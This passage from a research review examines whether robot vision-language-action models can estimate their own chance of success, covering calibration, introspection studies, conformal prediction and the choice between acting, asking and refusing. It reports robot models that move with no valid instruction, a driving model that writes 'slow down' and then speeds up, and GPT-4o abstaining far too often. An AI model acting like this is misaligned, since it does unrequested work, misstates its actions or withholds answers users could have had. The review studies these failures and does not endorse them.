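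To counter this, Larchenko gave the last 20 frames of each successful attempt 20 times the usual weight in the loss. If 20% of the training images of an almost finished fold came from successes, the extra weight would raise the estimate from 20% to (0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8) ≈ 83%. Which figure is closer to the true chance of success depends on how long the failed attempts remained in that state.

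Larchenko later calculated how far the training should have trusted the predictions:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,\hat{V})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{V})}$$

Here $G$ is the reward an attempt went on to earn and $\hat{V}$ is the prediction of $G$, based on the success head. The value is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. The estimates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the garment and the stage of training, with a median near 0.5. At 0.5, when a prediction is 20 points higher, the result is only about 10 points better on average, so the predictions were too extreme. The estimates measure the success head only roughly, because $G$ and $\hat{V}$ also subtract the reward already earned for partial folds.

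Another output estimated whether a proposed sequence of movements would turn out better or worse than the success head's prediction. Its estimates had practically no correlation with what happened, but the robot consistently did better when it used them to pick the best of two or three proposed sequences than when it used just one. Larchenko suspects that picking this way helps only in rare situations where the proposals differ a lot.

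Text can be a poor format for a yes-or-no judgment, which is one reason to use a separate output. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a VLM to judge robot videos and explain its verdicts. Producing both as free text limited its accuracy. A separate output for the verdict improved accuracy greatly, but the verdict could then contradict the written explanation. A robot model with a success head might have the same problem. For example, the head might output a 30% chance of success while the model writes that the attempt is going well.

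| System | Which network predicts | Form of the prediction | Labels | From this policy's attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π\*0.6 | A separate value function | Probabilities of 201 cost levels | Outcome and duration | Partly |
| VLAC | A separate, larger model in the robot tests | Progress, as text | Order of frames in demonstrations | No |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | The policy's own model, frozen during practice | Steps remaining, as tokens | Time to the goal in demonstrations | No |
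| Larchenko | The policy | A number from a separate output | Success or failure | Yes, including its earlier versions |

### Training action confidence to match outcomes

CalVLA uses outcome labels to train OpenVLA to give its action tokens higher probabilities in successful attempts than in failed ones. Godwin did this without adding a new output or any words. The confidence score $c$ is the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the seven dimensions of movement.

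Training compares a moment from a successful attempt ($c^+$) with one from a failed attempt at the same task ($c^-$). Both moments come from about the same point in their attempts, measured as a share of the total length. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\max\left(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-\right)\right]^2$$

If the successful moment scores 0.70 and the other scores 0.65, the gap is 0.15 short of the required 0.2, and the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2. This teaches the model to rank attempts, but the loss doesn't make a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of success.

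Godwin trained three versions with different random seeds on 11,378 pairs and tested each on 100 new configurations. AUROC is the average of the values at 130 and 260 steps into the attempts, counting only attempts still running at each point.

| Method | AUROC | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA's original action confidence | 0.45 | 58% |
| Best probe on the frozen model | 0.64 | 58% |
| CalVLA | 0.74 | 55% |

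CalVLA clearly improved on the original confidence score. Its lead over the best probe could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20. The probe has only 4,097 parameters and leaves the robot's movements unchanged, so it may be the more practical choice.

The approach also depends on the type of robot model. As Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out, π0 has no action-token probabilities to adjust. In π0-FAST, the tokens encode a compressed version of the movement, so a token's probability doesn't correspond to any one dimension of the movement.

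### Learning to reject an instruction

Some robot models learn to decline a task. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes a multimodal language model combined with a low-level robot policy and trained jointly with it. The system's vocabulary includes a special token for rejecting an instruction that doesn't fit what the camera shows. This token is closer to a statement than CalVLA's confidence score, because it has a fixed meaning that a person could read. But it doesn't indicate how likely the robot is to succeed at an instruction it accepts.

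Ordinary robot models often act even without an instruction. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every attempt, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in between 30.5% and 94.0% of attempts. When the instruction described an impossible action, two versions of the robot model GR00T N1.7 still completed some other task in 61% to 73% of attempts.

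Jang and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to move without a valid task to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a movement. One of the three remedies they tried was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which stopped none of the models. Another was a program that compared the first planned movements with those for an empty instruction and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked on empty and meaningless instructions for five of the six models.

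The third remedy was further training in which 15% of GR00T's instructions were replaced with empty, vague or random text, and the correct response to these was to hold still. The model then never completed a task when the instruction was empty or meaningless, though only one of three training runs produced a model that reliably kept the arm in place. All three models still moved the arm when the instruction was impossible. They had learned to recognise when there was no task, but their training contained no examples of impossible tasks.

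A robot that doesn't complete an impossible task may have failed rather than refused. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each instruction that has a false premise with a valid version from the same starting state. Not completing the impossible task counts as evidence of refusal only if the robot can complete the valid version and also suppresses the movements that belong to the original task.

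### Failures are expensive and labels go out of date

A model needs examples of its own failures to learn how often it fails, and a better policy takes longer to produce them. At a success rate of 95%, a robot needs about 2,000 attempts to produce 100 failures. If each attempt took 200 seconds, the time limit for π\*0.6's espresso task, that would take about 111 hours of robot time. Real failures can also damage equipment or create hazards, so Godwin suggests using existing recordings of supervised attempts, or simulated failures checked against real observations.

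A failed attempt can also include good movements made before anything went wrong. This is a particular problem for CalVLA, which lowers the model's confidence in the movements themselves. Godwin limited the problem by taking failed moments only from the last 130 steps of an attempt.

Labels also go out of date when the policy changes. If the data contain 400 attempts by an old policy that succeeded half the time and 100 by a new one that succeeds 90% of the time, the overall success rate is 58%. A predictor that fits these data perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the policies will underestimate the new policy's success rate by 32 percentage points.

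Larchenko reduced the share of each batch of old attempts by 2% per training round, halving it after about 34 rounds. The success estimates became extreme on attempts the network had already trained on, so the system saved each estimate at the time of the attempt and never recalculated it. Amin and colleagues restarted both networks from the same pretrained versions in every round to prevent drift, but kept the older attempts in the data.

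CalVLA has a smaller version of this problem. Its labels come from the original OpenVLA, but training on them produces a slightly different policy. The same would happen to any robot model that uses the same weights to answer and to move, because training it to predict its own success could change how often it succeeds. Developers would have to run the final version again to check its estimates.

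### Does predicting outcomes make the robot worse?

The results don't clearly show that learning to predict outcomes made CalVLA worse at control. Its success rate fell from 58% to 55%, but the three adapted versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53 of their 100 attempts, so the drop could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 50 configurations, the adapted versions averaged 57%, against 46% for the original. This second result is weaker evidence because Godwin had used that set to choose the training settings.

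There is also evidence that learning to judge progress can help a robot act. Zhai and colleagues compared VLAC with a version that was not trained to judge progress. After both had trained on about 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, the full model succeeded in 75% of attempts and the other in 16%. The version without progress training sometimes tried to place an object it had never picked up. Learning to hold still did not make GR00T worse at normal tasks. The three versions trained to hold still succeeded in 91.5% to 95.0% of attempts, compared with 92.5% for a version trained the same way without the changed instructions.

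Interference may depend on how strongly the prediction affects the shared weights. Larchenko weighted the success loss at a twentieth of the action loss but did not test the effect of this choice. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* blocks the gradients from the prediction loss to the shared weights, so that loss cannot change the robot's movements. The prediction can then use only the information that the policy already encodes.

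## Whether a stated estimate concerns the robot itself and can guide decisions

Suppose two robot policies share a backbone and can still answer questions. With the same table and wine bottle, policy A gets the bottle onto the rack in 90% of attempts and policy B in 40%. When asked for its own chance of success, each answers 75%. That may be a sensible guess based on how hard the task looks, but it doesn't reflect how well either policy performs it.

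Acting on this answer could cost the owner money. If a broken bottle costs 20 dollars and paying someone to move it costs 8, letting a robot with success chance $p$ try is cheaper when $20(1-p) < 8$, or when $p$ is above 60%. An answer of 75% therefore leads the owner to let both robots try. The expected loss is 2 dollars with A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and 12 dollars with B, which succeeds 40% of the time, so paying someone to move B's bottle would have been cheaper.

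Pooling the two policies in a calibration test can hide this problem. If the stated estimate had been 65% for both, and the test had included equally many attempts by each, the calibration error would have been zero.

### A test that swaps the policies

Three sets of estimates can show what an answer is about: A's estimates for itself, A's estimates for B, and an outside model's estimates for A. A and the outside model must have the same information, such as records of past attempts. If A gives itself and B the same chances, it is judging the task. If A's estimates for itself are accurate but the outside model's are equally accurate, they concern A, but the records are enough to produce them. A's estimates must be more accurate than the outside model's to provide evidence that A uses information about itself that others lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025)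 includes this advantage in its definition of introspection.

An owner doesn't need the robot to have that advantage. If an outside model with access to the robot's record gives equally good estimates, the owner can use those estimates without repairing the robot's language ability.

Comparing average estimates is too easy a test, because A could pass it by memorising that it usually succeeds 90% of the time. A harder version compares the policies scene by scene. Let $p_A(s)$ be A's true success rate from starting scene $s$ and $c_A(s)$ its stated estimate, with the same notation for B. The measure is the correlation across scenes

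$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_s\bigl(c_A(s)-c_B(s),\; p_A(s)-p_B(s)\bigr)$$

If models A and B judge only the scene, or adjust that judgment by a fixed amount for their overall success rates, the gap between their estimates is the same in every scene. Their estimates therefore can't reflect that A is unusually strong in some scenes or B unusually weak.

Each scene needs many attempts, because two policies that both succeed 60% of the time from the same scene will have different outcomes in 48% of paired attempts by luck alone.

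### The precedent in language models

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of comparison on language models. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second character, without letting it write the answer first. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

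In a second experiment, GPT-4o's behaviour was changed by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. In cases where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A similar test for a robot would be to retrain a policy so that it grasps worse, without giving it outcome labels, and check whether its stated chances of success fall. They would not fall if the model only remembered its old record.

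The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write no better than by always guessing the most common answer. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out its next word, which is impossible for a long response. A robot attempt is longer still, and its outcome also depends on friction and weight. If the robot model has an action expert, the movement also comes from parameters that the language head doesn't use.

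Predicting whether an answer will be correct is closer to the robot's problem, and there it is doubtful that a model has an advantage in predicting itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while those of Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama3-70B's correctness, were right 78.2% of the time. Records of past answers mattered more. One small model trained on the records of eight language models predicted their correctness better than eight separate predictors did, by about two percentage points on average. Likewise, a single outside predictor trained on the attempts of several robot policies might estimate their chances of success more accurately than the policies themselves could.

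In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests can hide self-knowledge. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activations were a good guide to the other's success. The researchers trained probes on each model's activations, then scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In this test, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its success for factual questions, but none for mathematics. Because the study used probes, it doesn't show that a model could state what its activations contain. It does suggest that a similar test on robots should use two policies with similar overall success rates but different weak spots.

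The closest evidence on stated estimates comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026). Kim and Moon asked vision-language models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual tasks before trying any evaluation question. The 26 open models in this analysis predicted 84% accuracy on average and reached 72%. A model's predictions identified the harder of two tasks 52% of the time, close to chance, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time.

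Training models on their past results only partly helped. They learned their overall success rate, even on kinds of tasks that were not in the training, but identified the harder of two such tasks only 48% to 68% of the time. A model trained on another model's results identified the harder task just as well. Similarly, a robot model trained on its outcomes could learn that it succeeds 40% of the time without learning that it has trouble with bottles.

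Once a model had answered five unlabelled questions of each kind, the probabilities it gave its own answers partly indicated where it was weaker than other models. For a robot, this favours asking for an estimate after the model has proposed a movement, though the estimate may still not be useful. OpenVLA's action-token probabilities, for example, ranked its attempts no better than chance.

A model's self-knowledge may also depend on training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models to get strong results, and finds no such ability in models without that training. If developers train a robot model to report on itself, the labels should come from the current policy. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained language models to report internal quantities such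 as the uncertainty of their next word. He argues that a model trained on outdated labels learns to infer the answer from its input, because the labels describe a state the model is no longer in. A robot model trained that way would go back to judging the scene rather than itself.

### Whether the words are connected to the actions

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) stresses that a model's accurate answers don't prove that it based them on its own state. A robot model's actions also may not match what it writes. One model wrote the correct answer to a sum and then picked up the wrong block. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between the plan a robot model writes and the outcome of its actions.

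Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this gap in driving models. Before choosing a path, their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names it, for example "turn right". They call this reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the path, and it can be functional without being faithful.

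The strict form, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the text to control the action. Let $o$ be the scene, $z$ the named manoeuvre and $a$ the path. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", written as $\mathrm{do}(z = \text{right})$, the path must follow the new text whatever the scene suggested:

$$p\bigl(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z=\text{right}),\, o\bigr) = p\bigl(a \mid z=\text{right}\bigr)$$

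Foutter and colleagues consider mechanistic faithfulness impractical to train for directly. They instead check behavioural faithfulness, which means that five pairs of stages agree, such as the scene and its description, or the justification and the path. A mechanistically faithful model would pass all five checks, but a model that chooses a path first and then writes an explanation to match could pass them too.

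The study first compared versions of Alpamayo, an existing driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often chose better paths even when a human annotator judged its reasoning to be equally good or worse. The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect disagreements between stages, and used it to reward another driving model for consistency. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance from an expert driver's path, so lower is better.

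| Training | Path error | All five pairs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Plus a reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency increased it, but at least one pair still disagreed in almost four scenes out of ten. Part of the gain may also be specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final results.

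In another test, researchers edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly and for the right reason, in both its words and its path, in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference, about five scenes versus three, could easily be chance. In one scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

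A stated success estimate, such as "30%", has to change when the causes of success change. It doesn't have to cause anything itself, unlike the words "turn right", which should cause the turn. A suitable test would move the bottle out of reach, or keep the picture the same and replace the policy with a worse one, and check whether the estimate falls. Foutter and colleagues didn't ask for success estimates, and their tests compared planned paths without letting the car drive, so there were no outcomes to predict.

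A model's confidence may also affect what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first required GPT-4o to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and calculated its confidence from the probability of its chosen answer. When they then allowed it to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions. A rise of ten percentage points in the earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

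To test for a cause, they intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, which gave a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $r$ on new questions:

$$r' = r + \alpha v$$

The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But the "confidence" in abstaining is the probability of choosing that option, so this measure is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also chose the questions for $v$ by the gap between the best answer and abstaining. The experiment shows that these activations control the decision, but it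 is weaker evidence that the model acts on a separate sense of whether it is right.

They also asked four models to rate their confidence in their answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, but they improved predictions of when a model would abstain. Stated confidence can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even when it is a poor guide to success. The steering experiment measured answer probabilities rather than verbal ratings, so the evidence on the ratings is only correlational.

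Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on a robot model. Most VLAs can't abstain, so the experiment would have to test whether pushing the activations in such a direction changes both the stated estimate and the movement. GPT-4o was far too cautious when told to answer only above a given confidence. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even if the required level was only about 46%. An owner should therefore ask the robot for a number and apply the threshold outside the model.

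### What labelled attempts can correct

A record of successes and failures can be used to correct the two policies' 75% estimates. After 100 attempts with each policy, the owner would know B's success rate to within about ten percentage points and could replace its 75% with about 40%. When a policy's estimates vary, Platt scaling can correct them for being too high or too low overall, but it cannot change their order because it fits an increasing curve. If B's estimate is 80% before its typical failures and 70% before its typical successes, the corrected estimates will still be higher for the failures. Fitting a separate curve for each task can change the order between tasks, but it requires recorded outcomes for every task and does not change the order within a task.

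Conformal prediction turns any score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the owner wants to stop at most 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded. They collect $n$ successful attempts, compute a warning score for each, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-0.1) \rceil$$

With 99 attempts, the threshold is the 90th score, counting from the lowest, and the robot stops whenever a new attempt scores higher. If the new attempt would succeed and comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that it lands above the 90th score is at most 10%.

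The guarantee holds even if the score is a random number. A random score stops about 10% of successful attempts and about 10% of failures. For 70 successes and 30 failures, the table compares a random score with one that has an AUROC of 0.88, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Score | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Success rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 3 | 70% |
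| AUROC of 0.88 | 7 | about 19 | about 85% |

Both rules meet the same guarantee, but the random one leaves the success rate unchanged and gives the owner ten fewer attempts. In a real case, *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) adds a conformal rule for abstaining to VLAs that generate several candidate movements by perturbation. The guarantee holds, but the policy's internal signals are poor scores because they measure the perturbation instead of the policy's uncertainty.

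### Acting, asking or requesting correction

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use conformal prediction to decide what a robot should do about its uncertainty. In their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, the robot's policy proposes ten action sequences. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show next, predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes these results in words. A second VLM, the verifier, gives a probability to each description and to "none of the above".

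The verifier is often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate it on labelled examples. Each example is a whole task in which the verifier has to choose two or three times. If $\mathcal{Y}^*_i$ is the set of correct options at choice $i$, and $x_i$ is the information available then, the example's score is

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^*_i} P(y \mid x_i)$$

This uses the lowest probability the verifier gave to any correct option at any point in the task. With 80 examples and a target of 85%, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the 69th-lowest score. On a new task, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$. The next table applies an invented cut-off of 0.3 to the probabilities from an illustration by Yuan and colleagues, in which the robot must put a block into a hole.

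| Request | Misses the hole | Back left | Back right | None of these | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| Hole on the side of my dominant hand | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask which side |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request correction |

When only "none of these" remains, a person guides the arm through the task, and a small additional network learns from the correction.

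The guarantee is that the kept options include all the correct ones in at least 85% of cases. A verifier could achieve this by keeping everything and asking constantly, so the probabilities still have to be good. Yuan and colleagues improve them by having the verifier list what the person might mean, judge the options under each meaning $\theta$, and combine the results:

$$P(y \mid \text{options}, L) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \text{options}, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L)$$

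where $L$ is the instruction. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the success rate with 20 clear instructions and the second with 20 ambiguous ones.

| Task | Policy alone | Uncalibrated verifier | Calibrated verifier that can ask | After learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg, simulated | 45%, 25% | 65%, 25% | 60%, 55% | 70%, 65% |
| Cup into a bin, real robot | 35%, 35% | 80%, 50% | 85%, 65% | 90%, 80% |
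| Block into a hole, real robot | 30%, 30% | 65%, 40% | 70%, 55% | 75%, 70% |

With clear instructions, calibration changed the result by one attempt in 20 on each task. It helped when the instructions were ambiguous and the robot could ask the person what they wanted. The results therefore support using calibration to decide when to ask, but provide little evidence about whether it helps predict a fumbled grasp.

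The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, that the world model's predictions match what would happen, and that the descriptions are correct and complete. A slipping bottle could violate the last two assumptions. The 85% counts correctly recognising that the policy can't do the task as a right response, so it is not a success rate.

The system addresses the problem of policies A and B giving the same 75% estimate, because its verifier judges the predicted results of the policy's own movements. Replacing A with B would therefore change the verifier's input. But the verifier produces the estimate, and the policy in these experiments had no language at all.

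A guarantee about which options to keep also ignores how much each mistake costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the costs. His system estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about it costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise unsafe, executing is cheaper than asking when

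$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to exceed 18/19, or about 95%.

Such a rule needs finely graded estimates. Derner also tried using only the vote among ten answers from a language model. The vote was often unanimous, which left the rule with one calibrated probability for most instructions. In two of six model set-ups, that probability was so low that the robot would never have executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved this. A robot model that answers "80%" before nearly every attempt would cause the same problem, because any threshold would let it try almost everything or almost nothing.

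The full system had an average cost of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new settings, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons. All of these decisions were about text, and no robot attempted the tasks. For a success estimate, the costs would have to cover failure on a clear instruction.

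### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked an action-trained VLA for its probability of success and scored the answers against its own attempts. Several studies come close but obtain the estimate in other ways. Godwin used action-token probabilities, Huang and colleagues used internal activations, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tried both. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, predicted OpenVLA's failures from features extracted from its activations. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a separate network that estimates the chance of success if the robot carries out a proposed movement and then continues with the same policy.

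*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a policy's uncertainty at the first observation with its success rate over repeated attempts. The missing experiment would make the same comparison using the model's stated estimate instead of the uncertainty score.

The test needs two policies that can still use language and have similar success rates but different weaknesses. One could be the merged π0.5 of Aissi and colleagues, which succeeded in about 90% of its LIBERO attempts and recovered most of its ability to answer questions about pictures. The other could be a π0.5 fine-tuned on different demonstrations and then merged in the same way. Running each policy 20 times from each of 200 starting scenes would take 8,000 simulated attempts. The scenes should include moved and unfamiliar objects, because there is little to predict if a policy nearly always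 succeeds.

Before each set of attempts, the researchers would ask each policy for its chance of success as a percentage and also compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". They would record the total probability of those two words to check that the language head still works. They would then compare the stated estimates with four alternatives: each policy's average success rate, the original VLM's estimates, the estimates of an outside VLM given the policy's record, and a probe on the policy's activations. If the probe predicted success much better than the stated estimates, the network would contain information that those estimates don't reflect.

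The policy swap would use the same scenes, and each model would estimate both policies' chances from the same records. The researchers would then train both models to estimate success using outcomes from half of the tasks, run them again to get current success rates, and test their estimates on the other half. Finally, they would change how one policy moves, without giving it any new outcome labels, and ask for its estimate again. If its success rate fell from 70% to 40% but its estimate stayed at 70%, the estimate would describe the policy before the change.
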